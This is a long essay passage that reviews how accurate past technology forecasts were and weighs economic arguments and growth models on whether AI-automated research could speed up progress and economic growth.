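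His advice was wrong on either timetable. An American doctor who began the usual five years of training in 2017 finished in 2022 and entered a profession short of staff. Deena Mousa reported in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay was 48% higher than in 2015. American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for use in radiology by then, but most detected only one or a few conditions. Insurers and regulators also treated software that worked without a doctor very differently from software that assisted one. Radiologists also spend much of their time on work other than reading scans, such as advising surgeons and checking that patients get the right scan.

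Hinton's forecast about capability has held up better than his advice. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 Swedish women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk and most scans needed only one reader. AI sorting cut the number of readings by 44%, a saving that would matter a great deal to a hospital, but radiologists still read the scans. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, which met the trial's test for being no worse than ordinary screening.

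In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The direction remains plausible, but knowing it would not have helped a medical student choosing a specialty in 2016.

### Self-driving cars

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. He was right if rides with an employee behind the wheel count, since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering them to members of the public near Phoenix in April 2017. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until October 2020, about three years after his deadline.

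Others predicted widespread use of self-driving cars. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that they would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, in a few cars in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat.

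In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Lyft gave about 16 million a week in 2024, nearly all with human drivers. Driverless taxis are a real and fast-growing business, but they provide only a small part of the transport that Zimmer expected them to dominate by 2021.

Much of the delay came from rare situations. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a human driver, so most of the commercial value arrives only when the car can handle the remaining 1%. Mistakes also set companies back. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

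### Forecasts that were too low

The best-known underestimate concerns mobile phones. In the early 1980s the telephone company AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey how many would be in use by 2000. *The Economist* reported in October 1999 that the answer was 900,000 worldwide, though many later accounts say the figure was for the United States alone. McKinsey's report is not public, so both versions are second-hand. The forecast was far too low in either version, since the American industry association counted about 109 million subscribers in the United States at the end of 2000. In 1994 AT&T paid more than $11 billion for the mobile phone company McCaw Cellular to get back into the market.

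Even people who build a technology can expect too little of it. Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that made the first handheld mobile phone, told the *Christian Science Monitor* in 1981 that mobile phones would never replace local wired ones, because they would not be cheap enough even "beyond our lifetimes". In the second half of 2016, while Cooper was still alive, a federal health survey found for the first time that most American homes had mobile phones but no landline. He had judged the market by phones that were heavy, expensive and useful mainly in cars, and underestimated how far prices would fall.

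Forecasters made a similar mistake about solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency's main scenario projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, and by the end of 2024 it had about 1,865 gigawatts, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. The campaign group Greenpeace's 2009 scenario of 921 gigawatts by 2030 had looked very optimistic, but the world passed that level in 2022.

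The International Energy Agency says its scenarios show what would follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. This is a partial defence, but many governments and investors used them as forecasts, and the scenarios repeatedly had annual installations level off soon after publication. Meanwhile, the cost of solar panels fell by roughly 20% each time total production doubled, so more installations lowered prices, and lower prices led to more installations. Growth from 23 to 1,865 gigawatts is more than six doublings, which at that rate would cut the cost by about three-quarters. Actual panel prices fell even further.

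Thirty years earlier, forecasters had been too optimistic about solar energy rather than too pessimistic. In June 1979 President Jimmy Carter set a goal of getting 20% of American energy from the sun by 2000, counting hydropower and wood. The actual share in 2000 was about 6%.

Three well-known forecasts underestimated the internet. In *Newsweek* in February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll mocked predictions that people would shop online and that online news would replace the daily paper. He also said that no computer could replace a good teacher, and that forecast was more accurate than Edison's or Suppes's. In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, predicted that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, which it did not. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in *Red Herring* in 1998 that the internet's growth would soon slow drastically,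 and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would look no greater than the fax machine's. The number of internet users grew from fewer than 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005.

Expert knowledge did not separate the good forecasts from the bad. Stoll and Metcalfe knew computer networks as well as almost anyone, and so did Bill Gates, who told Microsoft in his May 1995 internal memo "The Internet Tidal Wave" that the internet mattered more than anything else in its business.

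### What systematic scorings found

Measuring how often forecasts are right requires a list made before the outcomes were known, rather than individual stories. The best-known list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*

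The ratings ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one so bad that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

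Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than this result justified. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) considered whether they might have meant something weaker. He noticed that they followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, give or take a factor of five. Five to one in favour is a probability of 83%, so they must have given the main list a higher probability than that. If so, their error was far larger than the overconfidence people usually show in tests of general knowledge. But Muehlhauser pointed out that nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely these innovations were, so it is hard to know whether 45% was a good score.

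*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reported a much better result. Kott and Perconti, who worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts about land warfare in roughly 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including one novel. Between four and ten senior Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) cited this figure as a reason for NATO to use such forecasts in planning research.

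The test was fairly easy to pass. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had built and tested a complete system, sold it commercially or used it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti did not require armies to have adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as technology. They also left out forecasts too vague to score. But they removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds", which made some forecasts sound more certain than their authors had intended. One novelist predicted an aircraft with an electromagnetic gun, while another author predicted that no ground or air platform would have one, so at least one forecast had to be wrong.

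Kott and Perconti contrast their figure with a 2013 study led by Shannon Fye, in which only 14% of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded. The two studies defined success differently. Fye's team required the event to happen within a margin of the predicted year equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 1996 about 2020, the event would have to occur within about seven years of 2020. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, the same forecast would count as a success even if the technology had appeared in 2001. Forecasters may therefore be fairly good at naming technologies that will exist by some date and much worse at saying when they will arrive.

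Both military and civilian forecasters did best on information technology. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in every other field. He suggested this was because steady trends in computing power and cost were already visible in 1967. These results are more encouraging for forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do than for forecasts of how AI will change factories, transport and medicine.

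Drawing on Kahn and Wiener's book, John Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argued more broadly that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicine and daily life would have expected far more change than occurred, except in electronics. Kay noted that productivity had also grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the previous 25 years, and suggested that one extraordinary industry had made people exaggerate the speed of change everywhere else, though he was writing during the brief productivity revival of the late 1990s.

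### Inventions and their effects

A study of science-fiction writers shows most clearly the difference between what a technology can do and what people will do with it. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories, not for accurate forecasts. Over about eight weeks, Arb collected predictions from roughly a third of their non-fiction and had contractors score them. Karnofsky's summary includes only predictions for at least 30 years ahead.

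Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives separate results for predictions about technical capability alone. Subtracting these from the totals leaves the predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. The table omits predictions that the scorers found ambiguous.

| Author | All predictions | Technical capability | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
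| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers predicted technical capability more accurately than economic and cultural effects, with combined success rates of about 51% and 35%. Clarke made most of the predictions, so the combined figures depend heavily on him, and Asimov's 73% rests on only 15 cases. Predictions about society may also have been vaguer, and the scorers may have judged them more harshly.

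But an older, independent study found the same thing. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Specialists in a field did no better than other forecasters, which fits the mixed record of the internet experts.

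Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario is a recent example of the same pattern. Its technical predictions were accurate, but most of its social ones failed. Several of the institutional cases follow it too. For example, Giuliano did not foresee how people would use their printers, although Pake correctly predicted what would be on his desk in 1995.

Karnofsky called the three writers' overall record "fine". In his view, people often get 40 to 50% of interesting long-range predictions right, and their real failing is overconfidence. He had a stake in this conclusion, because he has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history and wanted to know whether such claims deserve attention. He admitted his verdict was a judgement call, since no agreed score separates good forecasting from bad.

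Other scorers are much less generous. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has put his own accuracy at 86%, but a strict reading of the Wikipedia list that a supporter cited for this figure gives about 7%. The independent assessments that Karnofsky cites fall in between. In them, Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were right about as often as they were wrong, and those for 2019 were wrong nearly three times as often as they were right. The scores differ this much because many predictions combine several claims, and a lenient judge gives credit for the part that came true. A strict judge also rejects a prediction that came true for a different reason from the one its author gave.

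Kurzweil and others extended exponential curves without examining what had produced them, a weakness that the strict approach reveals and hit rates do not. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within ten years. The worldwide gain at the time was closer to 0.3 years per year, and much of it came from poor countries reducing early deaths, which could not continue at the same speed once they had caught up. Karnofsky stresses that today's forecasters often attach probabilities to their predictions and consider counterarguments. This should make them less overconfident, but it does not justify extending a trend without a good reason to expect it to continue.

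### Forecasts of faster growth

Kurzweil also wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that its underlying growth rate would keep accelerating. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, found that from 2002 to 2024 annual growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021. The 2021 growth was a recovery from the pandemic recession.

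The same article revisits a 2005 essay by the economist Arnold Kling about whether AI could pay for America's growing pension and health costs. Kling wrote that the economy would have outgrown those costs if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. That sets a clear threshold of 5^(1/20) − 1, or 8.4%, growth a year, though it was a condition in one of four scenarios and so not quite a failed prediction.

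FAI puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 recently, which would be an increase of about 60%, but the two figures seem to use different price levels. In constant prices, official data show a rise of roughly 30%, or about 1.3% a year. The condition failed by a wide margin on either calculation.

Kurzweil replies that GDP misses the value of free or cheap digital products. A smartphone counts for a few hundred dollars, although it can do things that no amount of money could buy in 1965. This argument has some merit, but if the benefits do not appear in taxable income, they cannot pay for pensions, which was Kling's question. Counting unmeasured benefits as growth also makes the original forecast of faster growth much harder to refute.

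Claims of this kind are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams studied the growth of coal production and extended its pattern of doubling to technology and human thought. In 1909 he predicted, wrongly, that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Do errors lean towards "too soon"?

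Most of the failed forecasts in the scored lists were too optimistic. More than half of Kahn and Wiener's innovations did not arrive by 2000, and Kurzweil's record got worse as his deadlines moved further away. But the usual scoring method exaggerates this tendency, because it counts a forecast as correct if the technology arrives any time before the deadline. A forecast that a technology will exist by 2000 fails if the technology arrives in 2010 but succeeds if it arrives in 1975, even though the second error is 25 years and the first is ten.

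Lists of predictions also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this a profound limitation of their own study, because they think failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears. A fair test would use forecasts of quantities, such as sales or installed capacity, which can be too low as well as too high. In that test, the solar scenarios and the mobile phone estimate would count as large misses.

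The examples suggest that optimistic and pessimistic errors have different causes. Edison, Thrun, Zimmer and Musk all had something to sell, and they predicted that institutions would change as soon as their product was good enough. The consultants and energy analysts assumed that prices, products or policies would stay close to what they were. Cheap, standardised products that people could buy one at a time, such as phones and solar panels, spread faster than the cautious forecasts predicted. Products that required a school, a hospital or a regulator to change its procedures usually took longer than enthusiasts expected. This pattern comes from only a few well-known cases, but it fits the causes of the delays better than a rule that technology always arrives late.

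Wise found that predictions of no change were about as unreliable as predictions of change, so the record gives doubters only limited support too. Predictions of disaster have also failed. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted.

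### Famous failures and the forecasts nobody remembers

Most people know the history of forecasting through collections of embarrassing quotations. These make forecasters look worse than they were, because a prediction that came true seems obvious in hindsight and is rarely repeated. If half of all predictions come true, but people retell the failures ten times as often as the successes, only one in 11 of the predictions they hear will have come true.

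Some of the popular quotations are not real. There is no good evidence that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that the world needed about five computers, or that the American patent commissioner Charles Duell said in 1899 that everything had already been invented. Others are quoted without an important qualification, as Hinton's usually is.

Forecasters can also seem more accurate than they were if people pick out their successes. In 2014 newspapers celebrated a 1964 essay in which Asimov described the world 50 years later. It correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have reached Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. But it also predicted ground vehicles travelling a foot or two above the road and life-size three-dimensional television in transparent cubes. Of all Asimov's predictions that Arb could score, 44% were right.

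## Why might AI change the world faster than earlier technologies did?

People who expect AI to change the world faster than earlier technologies did think electricity and computers are poor guides, because neither could take over the research that improved it. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

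Good also thought that somebody would probably build such a machine in the twentieth century, which didn't happen. His argument doesn't depend on the date, but "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor twice as good as itself, the successor designs one 50% better, and the next improvement is 25%. Progress would then be slowing down even though machines were doing all the research.

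### The threshold for an explosion

A growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 shows what the outcome depends on. In a simple form, research progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*φ* *R*^*λ*.

*A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means the efficiency of algorithms, so *A* doubles when researchers need half as much computing power to reach the same result. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If it is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If it is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the speed by only 1.68, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* (phi) sets how past progress affects further progress. If it is 1, a constant research effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If it is lower,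 that percentage shrinks as *A* rises, which economists describe as ideas getting harder to find.

Better algorithms increase the number of researchers if the researchers are AIs, but not if they are human. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* gives a speed of *A*^(*φ* + *λ*), and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(*φ* + *λ* − 1). Growth speeds up if *φ* + *λ* is more than 1 and slows down if it is less.

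Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *φ* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. In the table, *λ* is 0.75 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of *A* | Above the threshold (*φ* = 0.75, sum 1.5) | Below the threshold (*φ* = −0.25, sum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
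| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five (32-fold) | 34 months | 135 months |

Above the threshold, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. In practice, a shortage of chips or energy, or some physical limit, would have to end the process before then. Below the threshold, the same 32-fold improvement takes more than 11 years, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

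*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In the paper's model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of an explosion.

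### Is AI research above the threshold?

Knowing whether technology has grown faster than the research effort that went into it is enough to tell whether *φ* + *λ* is more than 1, without measuring *φ* and *λ* separately. When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of technology divided by that of effort equals *λ*/(1 − *φ*). As long as *φ* is below 1, this ratio is more than 1 exactly when *φ* + *λ* is.

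According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, American research effort has grown by more than 4% a year since 1930, much faster than total factor productivity in the economy as a whole. The ratio of productivity growth to growth in research effort is about 0.3, far below the threshold.

The ratio for AI software is much closer to 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a central estimate of 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), also from Forethought, estimated a roughly even chance that AI software research would accelerate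 itself.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have offered far too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, but keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, such as in chess ratings.

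The growth model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and the estimates suggest this problem has been milder in software than elsewhere. Thorstad's point about linear gains is harder to answer, since doubling an algorithm's efficiency does not double its intelligence. But the model's feedback loop requires only more AI researchers, not more intelligent ones, so his point weakens claims about vastly superhuman intelligence more than claims about faster research.

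For a loop that relies on adding researchers, the model assumes that doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating each other's work.

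In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the technological explosion goes ahead as before. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology, it happens later. If they only keep up with ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Researchers have hardly studied which case is realistic. Trammell suggests testing this by giving the same problem to ever larger teams of AI agents and seeing when extra agents stop helping. He still expects automated research to produce an explosion.

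### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the broader claim that AI could produce a hundred years of technological progress in ten. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold, because each year the systems become ten times cheaper to run and the supply of computing power grows 2.5-fold. This rapid growth makes little difference while AI contributes little to research. But they expect AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, perhaps much sooner, and total research effort would then grow at AI's pace.

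They calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. With *λ* at 0.75, speeding up progress tenfold takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort. To keep up that speed as ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by 29 over ten years. Together, the two increases multiply effort by about 620.

In their conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and no software explosion occurs. AI still becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year and the computing power available to run it doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In their model, this produces more than 300 years of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the growth in research effort required for a century of progress to 10,000-fold,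 and the conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of about a thousand. The argument therefore depends on AI matching human researchers and then becoming more efficient and plentiful for ten years, but not on an intelligence explosion.

Its weakest step is the allowance for experiments, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If some experiments are essential and cannot be sped up, no amount of thinking can make up for the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials still took years. They also expect AI to design far better experiments and to replace some of them with simulations.

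But the historical figures in their model describe total factor productivity in the whole economy. At 1.25% a year, productivity grows about 3.5-fold in a century. Growing that much in ten years would take 13% a year, compared with about 2% in the American private economy of the 1920s. Progress in mathematics and software could not produce 13% growth unless it also changed farms, hospitals and building sites. So a century's worth of inventions in a decade might not bring as much productivity growth as a century normally does.

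### Explosive economic growth

The best-known case for explosive growth is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy. For most of history, he argued, higher output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth sped up over thousands of years. This loop weakened in the late 19th century, when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI can replace workers, higher output could pay for more AI workers instead, and the loop would start again. Growth had already risen about tenfold, from around 0.3% a year to 3%, so Davidson did not think another tenfold rise, to 30%, could be ruled out in advance.

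The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed the report and praised its balance, but he thought 30% growth very unlikely. He pointed out that the tenfold figure depends on a guess about growth in the distant past. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth seem possible. Income growing at 30% would multiply about 700-fold in 25 years, while American incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to survive. Such growth would make airports, factories and skills obsolete almost as soon as anyone had paid for them, and their owners would use politics to resist. Jones also thought that the slowest parts of the economy would hold back the rest.

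In his response, Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive to early growth rates. But he wrote that an economist in 1600 could have used similar reasoning to wrongly dismiss growth of 3%. He also argued that large gains need not involve much new infrastructure. If everyone in the world could consume as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average income would rise about a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% annual growth. This example helps his argument less than it seems to, because people with that budget spend a lot of it on large houses in good locations and on other people's time. His other example, expert advice from AI on medicine, law or plumbing, is more convincing because such advice needs little besides computing power.

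Later work examines how several feedback loops combine. Better AI software speeds up research on chips, better chips speed up research on software, and higher output pays for more of both. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would die out alone, but loops through the economy that added 0.4 would bring the total above 1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which AI automated all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. The model leaves out whatever would stop growth from becoming infinite, so the six years are best read as a sign of how quickly the loops gain strength.

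In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the economics literature, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions, while automated research alone might not. If they are right, explosive growth depends heavily on robots and factories, which take longer to build than software.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model called GATE that combines economics with data on AI development. Growth in the model comes mainly from companies adding AI workers much faster than the human population grows. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of all economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it can do between 50% and 70%. To try to slow growth in the model, they then assumed that AI developers capture only part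 of the value they create, that investors doubt full automation is possible, and that workers who lose a task never move to another. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

GATE called for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and predicted 23% growth in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth figure extremely unlikely, and they could not fully explain why real investment was so much lower. The investment error matters because investment drives growth in the model. GATE also leaves out diffusion, since it counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. So the model is evidence against the claim that a few unautomated tasks must keep growth low, but it does not test the gradual view.

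### Has the feedback loop started?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether current AI is near the threshold. They multiply the strengths of three links, and the product must exceed 1 for AI progress to accelerate without extra people or computing power. They set the first link, the return to research, at 1, as above. For capability they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which makes the second link 6.5 in their units. The last link, from more capable AI to more research, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to speed up the company's research by that much.

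Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point has raised productivity so far by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of such effects. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

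They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. This is the most direct evidence available, but the result could easily change. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research effort, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% per point would be enough. An average can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%. If the true gain was only twofold, the average is 4%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

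Even if AI progress accelerates, it might do so only in some areas. AI could get much better at making algorithms more efficient, because a computer can check the results quickly, but improve much less at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than faster progress in every kind of ability.

### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

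The growth models mostly concern how fast AI could improve and how much it could produce. They do not explain why hospitals or schools would adopt it any faster than they adopted computers.

One argument is that AI can act as a worker and not only as a tool. Factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get much out of electric motors, but companies routinely hire people without redesigning the business. An AI that could do a whole job might use the same software, report to the same manager and follow the same rules as the person it replaced. Once one copy had learned the job, a company could run thousands. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workers would set off several feedback loops even without superintelligence, though some of these might take five to 20 years rather than a few months.

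The best objection is that this applies only to AI that can do the whole job. If an AI does 90% of a job, somebody must reorganise the work so that a person can do the rest, and the AI is then a tool like any other. Self-driving cars were in this position for years. New employees also depend on knowledge that colleagues pass on informally. They can lose their jobs or licences if they cause harm, but it is unclear who would be held responsible for harm caused by an AI.

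AI might also do some of the work needed to adopt it. Much of the cost of adopting computers came from rewriting old software, converting records, training staff and redesigning procedures. If AI did four-fifths of the reorganising in the earlier J-curve example, the firm would need to move two workers instead of ten, and output would fall by 2% instead of 10%.

There is some evidence from software that AI can speed up change. Airbnb reported in 2025 that it had used language models to convert nearly 3,500 test files to a new system in six weeks, a job its engineers had expected to take a year and a half. But the computer could check at once whether each converted file worked. There is no such check on whether a reorganised hospital works, and AI cannot give a regulator's approval or make a manager willing to take the risk.

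Some people who expect AI to change the world quickly accept that laws and professions will slow its spread, but think this will not matter for long. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes the claim that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything. This is plausible for technical problems such as controlling robots, but much less so for legal limits, which exist because people chose them.

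AI reaches users over networks that already exist, so a company can send a better model to every customer the day it is ready. One of the main reasons electricity spread slowly was that its networks had to be built first. But free online university courses also used existing networks, and few people finished them. Existing networks shorten the adoption lag but do much less to increase the intensity of use.

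### When institutions changed quickly

Institutions have sometimes changed much faster than the cases in the previous section suggest. American factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and car companies switched to tanks, engines and bombers. The government paid for many of the new plants, guaranteed to buy what they made, and could draw on millions of unemployed workers. Even so, Ford's bomber factory at Willow Run, begun in 1941, did not reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Fast conversion also did not make industry more efficient overall, since Field, whose work on the 1920s appears above, later found that productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1948.

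The pandemic changed office work even faster. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) estimates that Americans spent about 7% of paid workdays at home in 2019, about 60% in the spring of 2020 and 28% in mid-2023. Medicare, the American health programme for older people, covered about 840,000 remote medical visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020, after the government suspended rules that had restricted them. Most of the technology for both changes was already in place, and the emergency removed the obstacles to using it.

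Covid vaccines are the most useful precedent for AI because testing them and preparing for mass production took far longer than designing them. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after 11 months of tests and preparation for mass production. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s. Decades of earlier research helped, and companies saved time by overlapping the stages of their trials and building production lines before they knew the results, since governments had agreed to bear much of the financial risk.

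All these changes happened because governments and employers decided that delay was more dangerous than mistakes. Most of them also had equipment or research to build on. These precedents show that institutions can move quickly, but not that a better technology is enough to make them do so. Competition between companies or countries could create similar urgency about AI, but a serious accident could just as easily make governments more cautious.

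## What could slow change even if intelligence became cheap?

Most large projects, like Moderna's Covid vaccine, involve both thinking and waiting. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three years of design and seven of trials and approval. If AI makes design 100 times faster, the three years shrink to 11 days, but the project still takes slightly more than seven years. Making design instant would save only another 11 days, while halving the time for trials and approval would save three and a half years.

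The general rule is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a project becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the project becomes 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) times faster. Design is 30% of this project, so *p* is 0.3, and even infinitely fast design would make the project only 1.43 times faster. To finish it in a tenth of the time, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work.

A slow process can still produce many results. If cheap design lets companies start 100 projects instead of one, all 100 could be ready in seven years, provided there are enough hospitals, volunteers and inspectors for 100 sets of trials. Otherwise the projects have to queue. A seven-year delay removes most of the benefit from a forecast for the next decade but makes little difference to one for 2060.

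### When the scarcest input sets the limit

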